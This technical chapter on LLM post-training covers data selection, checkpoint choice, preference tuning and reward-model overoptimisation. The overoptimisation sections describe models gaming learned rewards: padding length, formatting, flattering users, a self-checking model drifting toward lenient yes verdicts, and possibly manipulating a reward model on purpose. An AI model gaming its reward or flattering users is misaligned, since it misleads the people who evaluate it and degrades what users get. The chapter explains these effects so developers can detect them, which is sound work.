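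Gradient-based selection doesn't ask whether an example is good in itself. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the loss changes with each weight, and every training example has its own. The developer collects a few examples of the target task, averages their gradients, and favours training examples that would move the model in the same direction. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, describe many such methods with one formula. At each training step, the update is

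u = the member of U closest to g

Here g is the average gradient of the target examples and U is the set of updates that the current batch of training data allows. In standard training, U contains only the batch's average gradient, so the target examples have no influence. If U contains every possible update, the model trains on the target examples alone. Selection lies between these two cases, because U contains the average gradients of various subsets of the batch.

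Suppose a model has only two weights, the target gradient is (1, 0), and a batch contains three examples with invented gradients: A (0.9, 0.1), B (0.2, 0.9) and C (−0.7, 0.2).

| Update | Gradient | Distance from (1, 0) | Distance from (0.5, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three examples | (0.13, 0.40) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| A and B | (0.55, 0.50) | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| A alone | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.14 | 0.64 |

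With the target g at (1, 0), the program keeps only A. But g is estimated from a few examples and may be inaccurate. If a larger sample would have given (0.5, 0.6), keeping only A is worse than using the whole batch. A more flexible selection method follows the target more closely, including its errors. Hu and colleagues therefore use the general training data to keep the model from overfitting to a small target set.

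They report that their methods beat earlier selection methods and standard training, which uses the examples without selecting among them, in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning with both learned and verifiable rewards. The gains were largest where the general data matched the target least, and standard training remained competitive where the two matched well. A developer with a broad mixture and a broad goal thus has less to gain from these methods than one with a narrow task and few examples of it.

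A fair test of any such method compares it with random selection of the same number of examples, over several random draws, and counts the compute spent on scoring. It also needs a held-out benchmark, because developers sometimes use a benchmark's own examples as the target for selection, and a higher score on that benchmark then shows only that the selection worked as designed.

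## Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who has settled on a training recipe still has to pick one checkpoint from the run. The supervised run for Rufus-Air saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which left about 70 to choose from. Developers in machine learning traditionally choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but in instruction tuning, later checkpoints often give better answers.

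### How answers can improve while the loss rises

Validation loss penalizes a model for favoring good answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. It also rises sharply when the model is confident and wrong. The table describes a hypothetical test of ten questions with one-token answers.

| | After one epoch | After five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model gets right | 6 | 7 |
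| Probability of the right answer on these | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Questions the model gets wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Probability of the right answer on these | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Average loss | 0.79 | 1.21 |

The later checkpoint answers one more question correctly than the earlier one, but its loss is 50% higher. Its three confident mistakes account for 97% of that loss. A user who gets the model's most likely answer would be better off with the later checkpoint.

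Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised model for 16 epochs and found that it overfitted on validation loss after the first. More epochs still improved both its reward-model score and human ratings, so they chose the final supervised checkpoint by reward-model score on held-out prompts. In a separate test, their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of other labellers' choices, which is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another. But the next stage also trained against a reward model, so an answer style that the reward model overrated could raise a checkpoint's score during selection and then be rewarded again in training.

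When Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, they saw loss and answer quality diverge in the same way, so they picked a checkpoint by hand using a small development set. This choice was at least based on reading the answers, although another developer could not repeat it exactly. For Llama 2, also from 2023, Meta's researchers compared candidates by reward-model score between rounds of training and had people evaluate the major versions.

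### What choosing by loss costs

In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using a much larger model's searches as examples. After every epoch, they measured the small model's validation loss on the larger model's work for 818 held-out tasks, and its success rate on 3,000 other questions that it attempted by itself. Loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the success rate always peaked in the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given a success rate 2.1 to 6.7 points below the peak, with a median gap of 3.9.

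One of the seven-epoch runs went as follows:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 45.4% | 49.3% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 51.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The results rule out the first checkpoint, which had the lowest loss, but they don't show which of the last five is best.

A search agent is hard to judge by validation loss, because in use the small model has to continue from its own queries, including the bad ones.

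Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss reduced accuracy less in mathematics. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 completed runs, most of them on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. The best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points. On average, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32).

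Some evidence also favours validation loss. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models for four customers of their employer, Baseten. When the base model, dataset and recipe stayed the same, lower loss correlated with higher judged quality (rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88). The relationship did not carry over from one model family to another.

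Their data suit validation loss unusually well because a model had revised each training answer until it passed the customer's evaluation, which was later used to judge the fine-tuned models. Predicting the reference answer was therefore close to meeting that evaluation's criteria. Open-ended chat has no such link between the reference answer and the evaluation. Even on these tasks, a correlation of −0.38 is too weak to pick out a single model with any confidence.

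O'Neill and colleagues also found that the loss began to rise after about two epochs. Further training did not improve judged quality, as it had at OpenAI, and general instruction following got worse. A rising loss is a reason to test later checkpoints, but it doesn't show whether they are better or worse.

Validation loss is most useful for catching broken runs. When O'Neill and colleagues trained one model at a constant learning rate three times their recommended value, each run ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 above its lowest point. A rise of 1.7 means the probability of a reference token fell, on average, to less than a fifth of its earlier value. Without generating any answers, a developer can see that the last checkpoint of such a run is a bad choice.

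### The last checkpoint as a baseline

A selection method that works better than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss may still be no better than keeping the last checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu compared two methods with both alternatives. The first picks the checkpoint that answers the most held-out questions correctly. The second, checkpoint agreement, needs no reference answers. A program finds the answer that most of the run's checkpoints gave to each question, then picks the checkpoint that gave the majority answer most often. If five checkpoints answer 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, the three that answered 12 each get a point, even if the right answer is 15.

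The researchers then measured accuracy on questions they had not used to choose checkpoints. The figures below are differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, for 60 mathematics runs and 12 commonsense runs.

| Task and method | Compared with lowest loss | Compared with last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | +0.71 | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.85 | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
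| Commonsense, correct answers | +1.05 | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Commonsense, agreement | +1.08 | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Both methods clearly beat choosing by loss, but neither clearly beat using the last checkpoint. More validation questions helped a little. Choosing by correct answers improved results by 0.32 points more in mathematics with about 310 questions than with 32, and by 0.87 points more on the commonsense questions with 1,024 than with 32.

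The researchers also measured how much of a chosen checkpoint's lead is luck. They picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the test questions and compared it with the last checkpoint on each half. It led by 1.33 points on the half used to select it and by 0.05 on the other, so almost all of its lead was luck. Comparing recipes inflates the winner's score in the same way.

The Wikipedia-search runs fit this pattern. In the 12 runs that trained on complete searches by the larger model, the best checkpoint scored on average only about 0.3 points higher than the last, even on the same questions used to pick the best.

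These results don't prove that the last checkpoint is as good as any other, because the intervals include small gains from choosing a different one. The mathematics and commonsense runs were also short, at most 756 steps in the original set, and used tasks whose answers a program could check. A developer who trains for too long has more to gain from choosing a checkpoint.

### Rufus-Air's plateau and Olmo 3's merge

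For the supervised stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues at Amazon tested the saved checkpoints on GPQA, IFEval, IFBench and two years of AIME. The training loss, averaged over 50 steps, was 0.42 at the end of the first epoch, 0.38 at the end of the second and 0.34 at the end of the run, after 7,112 steps. The test scores levelled off within the first epoch and afterwards varied only within the noise.

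This is training loss, so its continued fall doesn't contradict the rising validation losses in other projects. It drops at each epoch boundary because the model has already been trained on the same examples and predicts them better.

The team kept the checkpoint from step 3,799, in the middle of the plateau, so the remaining 47% of the steps had no effect on the model they used. They don't explain why they chose it over its neighbours, but no reason was needed if the scores on the plateau differ only by chance. However, they observed the plateau on only five tests, none of which measured multi-turn instruction following. Two stages later, the model scored just 31.1 on Multi-challenge, a test of that skill. An earlier or later checkpoint might have been better at it.

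After comparing candidates by benchmark and by hand, Ettinger and colleagues merged two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 instead of choosing between them. The weights of a merged model are

θ = a · θ₁ + (1 − a) · θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has a single weight whose best value is 3, and the loss is the squared distance from 3. Two runs end at 2.6 and 3.6, with losses of 0.16 and 0.36. Averaging the two weights gives 3.1, with a loss of 0.01, because one was too low and the other too high.

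Averaging can also ruin a model. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another will return the input unchanged if the weights are 1 and 1, or −1 and −1. Averaging these solutions gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always returns zero. Large networks have many such equivalent solutions. Merging usually works only when both runs start from the same model and their weights stay close enough together, as they often do when two runs fine-tune one base model.

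A merged model takes no longer to run than either of its parents and needs no further training. But it makes its own mistakes, so the developer has to test it like any other candidate.

### Choosing a starting point for preference tuning

When another training stage follows, the developer needs the checkpoint that will lead to the best model after that stage, which may not be the one that gives the best answers now. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Select Before Use* that the supervised checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often a poor starting point for preference tuning. They attribute this to a conflict between supervised fine-tuning, which rewards imitation, and preference tuning, which requires the model to tell better answers from worse ones.

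The formula behind DPO shows why the starting point matters. Rearranging its best solution for a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r gives

ln[π*(y_c|x) / π*(y_r|x)] = ln[π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] + (r_c − r_r)/β

The left side measures how strongly the tuned model favours the chosen answer. It equals how strongly the supervised checkpoint favoured that answer, plus a shift that depends only on the rewards and β. With a reward difference of 1.5 and β = 0.1, the shift is 15. The starting values below are invented.

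| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio before preference tuning | −20 | −10 |
| Shift | +15 | +15 |
| Log-ratio after preference tuning | −5 | +5 |

After the same tuning, the model from checkpoint A is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. For checkpoint B it is the other way round. Validation loss cannot show this difference in advance, because it is computed from only one answer per prompt.

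Li, Wu and colleagues propose RewardRank, a score that estimates how far a checkpoint agrees with the preference data before any preference tuning. The simplest such estimate is the share of preference pairs in which the checkpoint gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) defines this share more generally as the probability that a model's ordering of two answers agrees with a reference preference.

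Suppose a checkpoint scores three pairs of answers by average log-probability per token. The preferred answer and the other answer score −0.8 and −1.1 in the first pair, −1.3 and −0.9 in the second, and −0.7 and −1.0 in the third. The checkpoint orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its agreement is 67%. Averaging per token keeps short answers from scoring higher merely because they have fewer tokens. Computing agreement doesn't require generating text, so it takes about as little compute as validation loss.

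Li, Wu and colleagues report that choosing the checkpoint with RewardRank raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% compared with baselines. That increase is relative, so a win rate of 10% would rise to 16.8%. It is also the largest gain they found, and the largest of several results tends to be partly luck. A model judges the responses, and the correction for length removes one of its biases but leaves its other preferences in place. The result is a good reason to try several starting checkpoints, but weaker evidence that people would notice a gain of this size.

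They obtained that figure with the training recipe of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023. That recipe was already known to be sensitive to its starting point. According to *Zephyr* (2023), the best model came from one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and three of DPO. With more than one supervised epoch, longer DPO training made the results worse. So the extra epochs that improved InstructGPT's supervised model would have harmed Zephyr during DPO.

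Loss is also a poor guide during preference tuning. After one epoch of DPO, Zephyr ranked all its training pairs correctly, a clear sign of overfitting, yet its scores from model judges did not drop. *LIONs* (2024) reports that neither the DPO loss on held-out pairs nor the margin between chosen and rejected answers tracked results on Arena-Hard. One likely reason is that the DPO loss can keep falling while the model becomes less likely to write either answer.

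Developers face the same problem before reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) says people commonly assume that the model with the best scores after supervised fine-tuning will also be the best after reinforcement learning, and calls this a trap. The most direct check is to run a short trial of the next stage from each of two or three shortlisted checkpoints. This is practical for DPO but can take a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

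### Choosing during reinforcement learning

The training reward keeps rising in most reinforcement learning runs, so developers usually pick a checkpoint by its benchmark scores. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used scores on MATH and IFEval, two of the three tests that the training prompts targeted. This is a good way to find the checkpoint where training most improved the skills it rewarded, but it doesn't detect losses on other skills, such as the smaller model's slight average drop on the other nine tests.

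In the coding stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues tracked pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v6. It was 67.9% at the first step and 74.5% by step 23, when many answers were hitting the length limit. They then doubled the limit to 128,000 tokens. The score peaked at 75.9% at step 33, and they took that checkpoint into the next stage. They also report the 7.3-point gain on LiveCodeBench as the result of the stage, so they used the same benchmark to choose the checkpoint and to measure its quality.

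Randomness in the answers probably inflated this gain very little. If each check used eight attempts at all 1,055 problems, that randomness would give the score a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 points. The best of 30 equally good checkpoints would then look about 0.7 points better than it was. The checkpoint may still suit these problems better than others, so a gain on an independent programming test would be stronger evidence of improvement.

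A more serious risk is damage to skills that the chosen benchmark doesn't cover. Rufus-Air scored 73.5 on GPQA before the coding stage and 67.9 after it. The two figures come from separate rounds of testing, which may explain part of the drop. But the drop was 5.6 points, and noise could explain only 4.1 points in Ettinger and colleagues' GPQA runs. The instruction-following stage then raised the score by 3.2 points. A developer who had tracked GPQA alongside LiveCodeBench might have taken an earlier coding checkpoint.

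### When scores disagree within a run

In the reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues tracked several scores. They used GPQA, where the model was weakest, to tune the stage, and accepted a drop in AIME only if it was within the noise. A developer who sets such rules before the run cannot adjust them later to suit a favourite checkpoint.

A guardrail works as follows with two scores and four invented checkpoints.

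| Checkpoint | Exact instructions | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 |
| B | 62 | 69 |
| C | 60 | 66 |
| D | 70 | 64 |

The developer can drop C because B is better on both scores. If the main goal is following instructions exactly, B is the best choice when the chat win rate may fall at most three points below A's level, and D is the best choice when it may fall by up to ten. An equally weighted average would also favour D over B, by 67 to 65.5, but it would not show the six points lost in chat.

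Olmo 3.1 is a real case of this kind. It came from extending the reinforcement learning run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which raised the model's IFBench score by about 20 points but lowered its AlpacaEval score by about 5. The drop is also larger than noise in the answers would explain. Based on these two scores alone, a developer would prefer the shorter run only if they valued one AlpacaEval point about four times as highly as one IFBench point.

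The AlpacaEval loss is harder to interpret than the IFBench gain, because it could mean that people would like the answers less or only that the style has moved away from what the judge model scores highly. A human comparison of the two checkpoints on a few hundred ordinary chat prompts would help settle this. The longer run is the better choice either way for a system that fills in forms or writes to strict formats, but the developer of a general chat product should wait for the human comparison. Checkpoints between these two are also worth testing, since most of the gain may have come before most of the loss.

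Even a single score can hide a conflict, when one checkpoint is steady and another is sometimes excellent and sometimes terrible. Xu and colleagues therefore combine three points of the distribution of scores:

S = P₅₀ − b(P₅₀ − P₂₀) + g(P₈₀ − P₅₀)

P₅₀ is the median score over all prompts, and P₂₀ and P₈₀ are the scores below which 20% and 80% of the answers fall. The weight *b* determines how much bad answers count against a checkpoint, and *g* determines how much good answers count in its favour. Suppose two checkpoints both have a median of 70, but one has P₂₀ = 60 and P₈₀ = 80 and the other has P₂₀ = 40 and P₈₀ = 90. With *b* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.2, the steady checkpoint gets 67 and the erratic one 59. The developer chooses the weights by judgement, and a model for medical questions would need a larger *b* than one for brainstorming.

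### A procedure

1. **Set the rules.** Before the run, the developer names the main score, the guardrails and the default, which will usually be the last checkpoint.
2. **Shortlist.** A program generates answers from every checkpoint, or every fifth one in a long run, and scores them on the development benchmarks. The developer uses validation loss only to spot broken runs, and keeps four to six checkpoints, always including the default.
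3. **Repeat.** The shortlisted checkpoints answer the same prompts again with fresh random choices. For open-ended prompts, a judge should rank their answers side by side. When Xu and colleagues did this, the checkpoint from step 2,000 beat the one from step 12,000 in 69% of comparisons, against 57% when the judge graded each answer separately. They also removed images with text so blurred that nobody could check the answers. The share of checkpoint pairs that swapped places between repeated tests then fell from 32.5% to 11.2%.
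4. **Estimate the certainty.** A program draws many random samples of the prompts and counts how often each checkpoint leads. If A leads B in about half the samples, the test can't separate them. Xu and colleagues send a small number of such unclear cases to people.
5. **Read answers.** Someone reads answers from two or three finalists without knowing which is which, including the prompts where they differ most. This can reveal faults that no score covers, such as needless repetition or a sudden change of language.
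6. **Confirm on fresh prompts.** The favourite and the default answer prompts that played no part in the earlier steps. If the favourite's lead disappears, the developer keeps the default.

The last step needs more prompts than most developers expect. If two checkpoints differ in whether they answer correctly on 10% of the questions, the difference between their scores on 300 fresh questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. Reducing the 95% margin of error to one point takes about 3,800 questions. A test that large is rarely worthwhile for neighbouring checkpoints, because if 300 questions can't separate them, choosing the wrong one will probably make little difference to the skill being tested. It makes more sense when the finalists come from distant parts of the run, where they may also differ in length, style or safety.

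## When training or selection exploits the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. It applies to automatic scores because a search for high scores finds both good answers and answers whose scores are too high. As the search gets stronger, answers of the second kind make up a larger share of the results.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a certain closing phrase, that a reward model always scores above everything else. A developer who tests the reward model on 1,000 ordinary pairs of answers will see the trick in about two of them, too few to notice. But a program that generates many answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score will choose an answer with the trick whenever one appears.

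| Answers generated | Chance that the winner contains the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The reward model is the same in every row, so its agreement with people on ordinary answers is of little use in predicting how well it will judge the answers a long search finds. Reinforcement learning can reach such answers after generating fewer in total, because each time the trick earns a reward, training makes it more common in the next batch.

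### Summaries that got worse as the reward rose

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect with human readers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Moderate optimization worked well. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the posts' authors in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

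The researchers also trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a weaker penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Labellers liked the summaries better at first, then less, and eventually higher rewards went with lower human ratings. One heavily optimised model summarised a man's wish to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a lazy colleague used much the same phrases, though they still gave the rough gist of each post.

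The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest score. When they used ROUGE, a text-overlap score, human ratings peaked with fewer summaries to choose from than when they used the reward model, and the peak was much lower.

A change in the model can also make a score agree less often with human judgments. The table shows how often three scores matched a labeller's choice of the better of two summaries.

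| Score | Summaries from the supervised model | Summaries from the model trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Probability under the supervised model | 54.3% | 47.3% |

The reward model's drop is less worrying than it looks, since labellers agreed with one another in only about 60% of the comparisons in the last column. ROUGE, however, went from slightly useful to useless. Testing ROUGE before the reinforcement learning stage would have given developers no reason to expect this, so they need to repeat the meta-evaluation on answers from the newly trained model.

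### Overoptimisation as a curve

Mapping the rise and fall in detail takes more human labels than most projects can collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and used the gold model to measure how quality actually changed.

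They measured the strength of the optimisation by how far it moved the model from its starting point. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL term from the reinforcement learning objective. For best-of-*n*, where a program keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the KL term has an exact value:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, suppose no answers tie, and let *u* be an answer's position when all the answers the model might give are ranked by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of *n* has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other *n* − 1 answers must all fall below it. The KL term is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) for the best of *n*, which is ln n plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

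Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-*n*

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss. Both depend on the reward model. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). In the example below, α is 1, β is 0.25, and the small reward model's own score rises as 1.2 × d. All three numbers are invented.

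| n | KL | d | Small reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The benefit peaks at about 147 answers, but 16 answers already bring 90% of it, and searching through 60,000 is hardly better than searching through four. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show the decline after the peak.

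The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000, so it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It can't hold very close to the starting model because its slope would be infinite there.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-*n* did for the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method can't be used to judge what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

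### Why the curve turns down

If the small reward model's score were true quality plus random noise, optimisation would disappoint but do no harm. With normally distributed quality and noise, the expected share of any gain that is real is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half the gain in score is real, as when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. The real gain would then keep rising with the score, so something other than random noise must explain the fall.

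Gao and colleagues attribute most of this effect to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. Optimisation will then push the model to write answers so long that the extra length only wastes the reader's time. The researchers had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

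Length may also correlate with quality without causing it, for instance because informed writers have more to say. A model can then earn more reward by writing longer answers that contain no more information. A model could also manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

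Larger reward models had a smaller β, so answers could improve for longer before getting worse. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, whereas training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance, so the larger one did not overoptimise sooner.

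In these experiments, the KL penalty gave no more protection than keeping an earlier checkpoint would have. It made the model stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings. Either way, a developer needs some independent measure of quality to know where to stop.

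New labels attack the cause more directly. Suppose a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model on the latest answers before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Two rounds instead of one would add 0.69βd, although Gao and colleagues did not test this extrapolation from the curve. Stiennon and colleagues worked roughly this way, training their last reward model partly on comparisons of summaries from models optimised against the previous reward model.

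These experiments also depend on the gold model being a fair substitute for people. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The top answer of 100 described a tornado. The small reward model scored it far above the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The curves therefore show how a small reward model diverges from a larger one. They don't show mistakes that both models make, so optimisation could go wrong earlier than the curves suggest when measured by people's real preferences.

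### Tests since 2024

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The paper uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models were more likely to learn length as a substitute for quality.

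*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the best-of-*n* experiment with newer and larger models. The gold model is a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters, and the small reward models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of training comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they searched through up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gain in the gold score.

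The gain grew very slowly, roughly with √(ln M). If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain, but M and √M fitted much worse. Growth was also slow when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

They derived this form from a simplified model in which the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. No method of using the comparisons can then gain more than

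σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL distance the developer allows, and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, a larger K only gives the model more room to exploit the reward model. For a large best-of-*n* search, K is about ln n − 1, so searching more than about 5.4pM answers does not raise the limit.

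These experiments used neither human judges nor a language model in training. A developer would also get the recorded gains only by stopping at the peak, which Aouad and colleagues could find because they had the gold scores. A developer with only the small reward model would probably do worse.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer prompts with several requirements. The model checked its own answers against a list of yes-or-no questions, and its reward was the share of yes verdicts. Because the same weights produced both answers and verdicts, training could raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the verdicts more lenient. It made the verdicts more lenient. By step 400, the measured reward had improved, but the model's score on IFEval, which checks answers with a program, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. If every verdict is yes,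 the model also has nothing to learn from, because all answers earn the same reward.

Checklists themselves were not the problem, since training with them raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points in other runs. Averaging over a checklist reduces random error. If the errors are independent, the average of five yes-or-no verdicts has a standard deviation of at most 0.22, compared with at most 0.5 for a single verdict. But averaging does not correct for a judge that is too lenient on every question. Dash and colleagues stabilised the self-checking version by also training it on verdicts known to be correct and penalising a general drift towards yes.

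### Signs of an exploited score

Growing length is the easiest sign to measure. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries, then had other people and the reward model choose between the old and new versions. When the improvement made the summary longer, people and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model both chose it 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, people chose it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%. A model trained against those choices would learn to write longer summaries. Longer summaries can still be better, and correcting for length lowered the preference for the team's best model only from about 70% to about 65%.

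Formatting can raise the score in a similar way. A program can count the words, headings, bold phrases and list items in each answer and compare the counts with those from the checkpoint before the training stage. If the counts have doubled on simple questions, someone should read the answers before trusting the higher win rate.

Flattery is harder to count. People tend to like agreement, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward it. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew suggests that this can happen. To test for flattery, a developer can write pairs of prompts that ask the same question, with the user stating a wrong opinion in only one. A model that has learned to flatter will answer the two differently. Human raters may miss the problem in ordinary evaluations because they may enjoy the flattery too.

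When the training score rises and an unrelated score falls, as in Dash and colleagues' experiment, the developer should suspect the training score first. This comparison works only if the two scores fail in different ways. Gao and colleagues note that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so a second reward model trained on similar data may also give high scores to outputs that exploit the first. A program that checks exact requirements, or a human rater, provides a better second score.

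Many teams could run a small version of Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. Having people compare five checkpoints from a run with the starting model, at 400 judgements per checkpoint and two minutes per judgement, takes about 67 hours. The margin of error is five points per checkpoint, which is too wide to locate the peak exactly but will show a serious decline that isn't visible in the reward.

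### Containment in Rufus-Air's last stage

Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air with a learned reward model only in the final stage, after the stages with rewards that are harder to game. They included it because answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked answers for harmful or incoherent content.

The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, so others can repeat the stage and look for its weaknesses. A length penalty lowered the reward of over-long answers, but only where that reward was positive. This cut-off is questionable because a reward model trained on comparisons has no meaningful zero. If all the answers to a prompt score below zero, the penalty does not apply to any of them, however long they are.

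The choice of prompts turned out to matter a great deal, and Chang and colleagues report three failures:

- Training on the unfiltered prompts of HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, damaged other skills, especially coding and instruction following.
- With the more varied prompts of HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
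- Prompts with complex requirements or tool use were unsuitable, because the reward model could not tell reliably whether an answer met the requirements.

They chose 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts, after dropping about a third of the set for missing, empty or degenerate answers. The reward model's scores on the datasets' existing answers would have supported a different choice, because the average gap between preferred and rejected answers was widest for HelpSteer3, at 6.7 points, and narrowest for HH-RLHF, at 4.2.

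During the run, the team also checked the reward on Arena-Hard v2 prompts every five steps. Because the same reward model did the scoring, this check could show whether the gains carried over to other prompts but not whether they were real. The other benchmarks they monitored give stronger evidence that the problem was contained, since they moved by at most 1.3 points. IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, and AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75.

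On Arena-Hard v2, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4, rather than the reward model, judged these comparisons. But both models could favor certain phrasing or formatting that readers don't, and Chang and colleagues used no second judge. The Arena-Hard prompts were also no longer a held-out test if scores on them during training influenced the choice of checkpoint.

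People could test these gains by comparing the two models' answers directly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 38.6% to 53.0% against a fixed opponent means that the final model should beat its predecessor in about 64% of direct comparisons on creative writing. The figure for hard prompts is about 62%. Four hundred human judgements of each kind could easily be enough to distinguish these rates from an even split. If people preferred the new answers only half the time, the stage would have taught the model to score better with automatic judges without making its answers better for readers.

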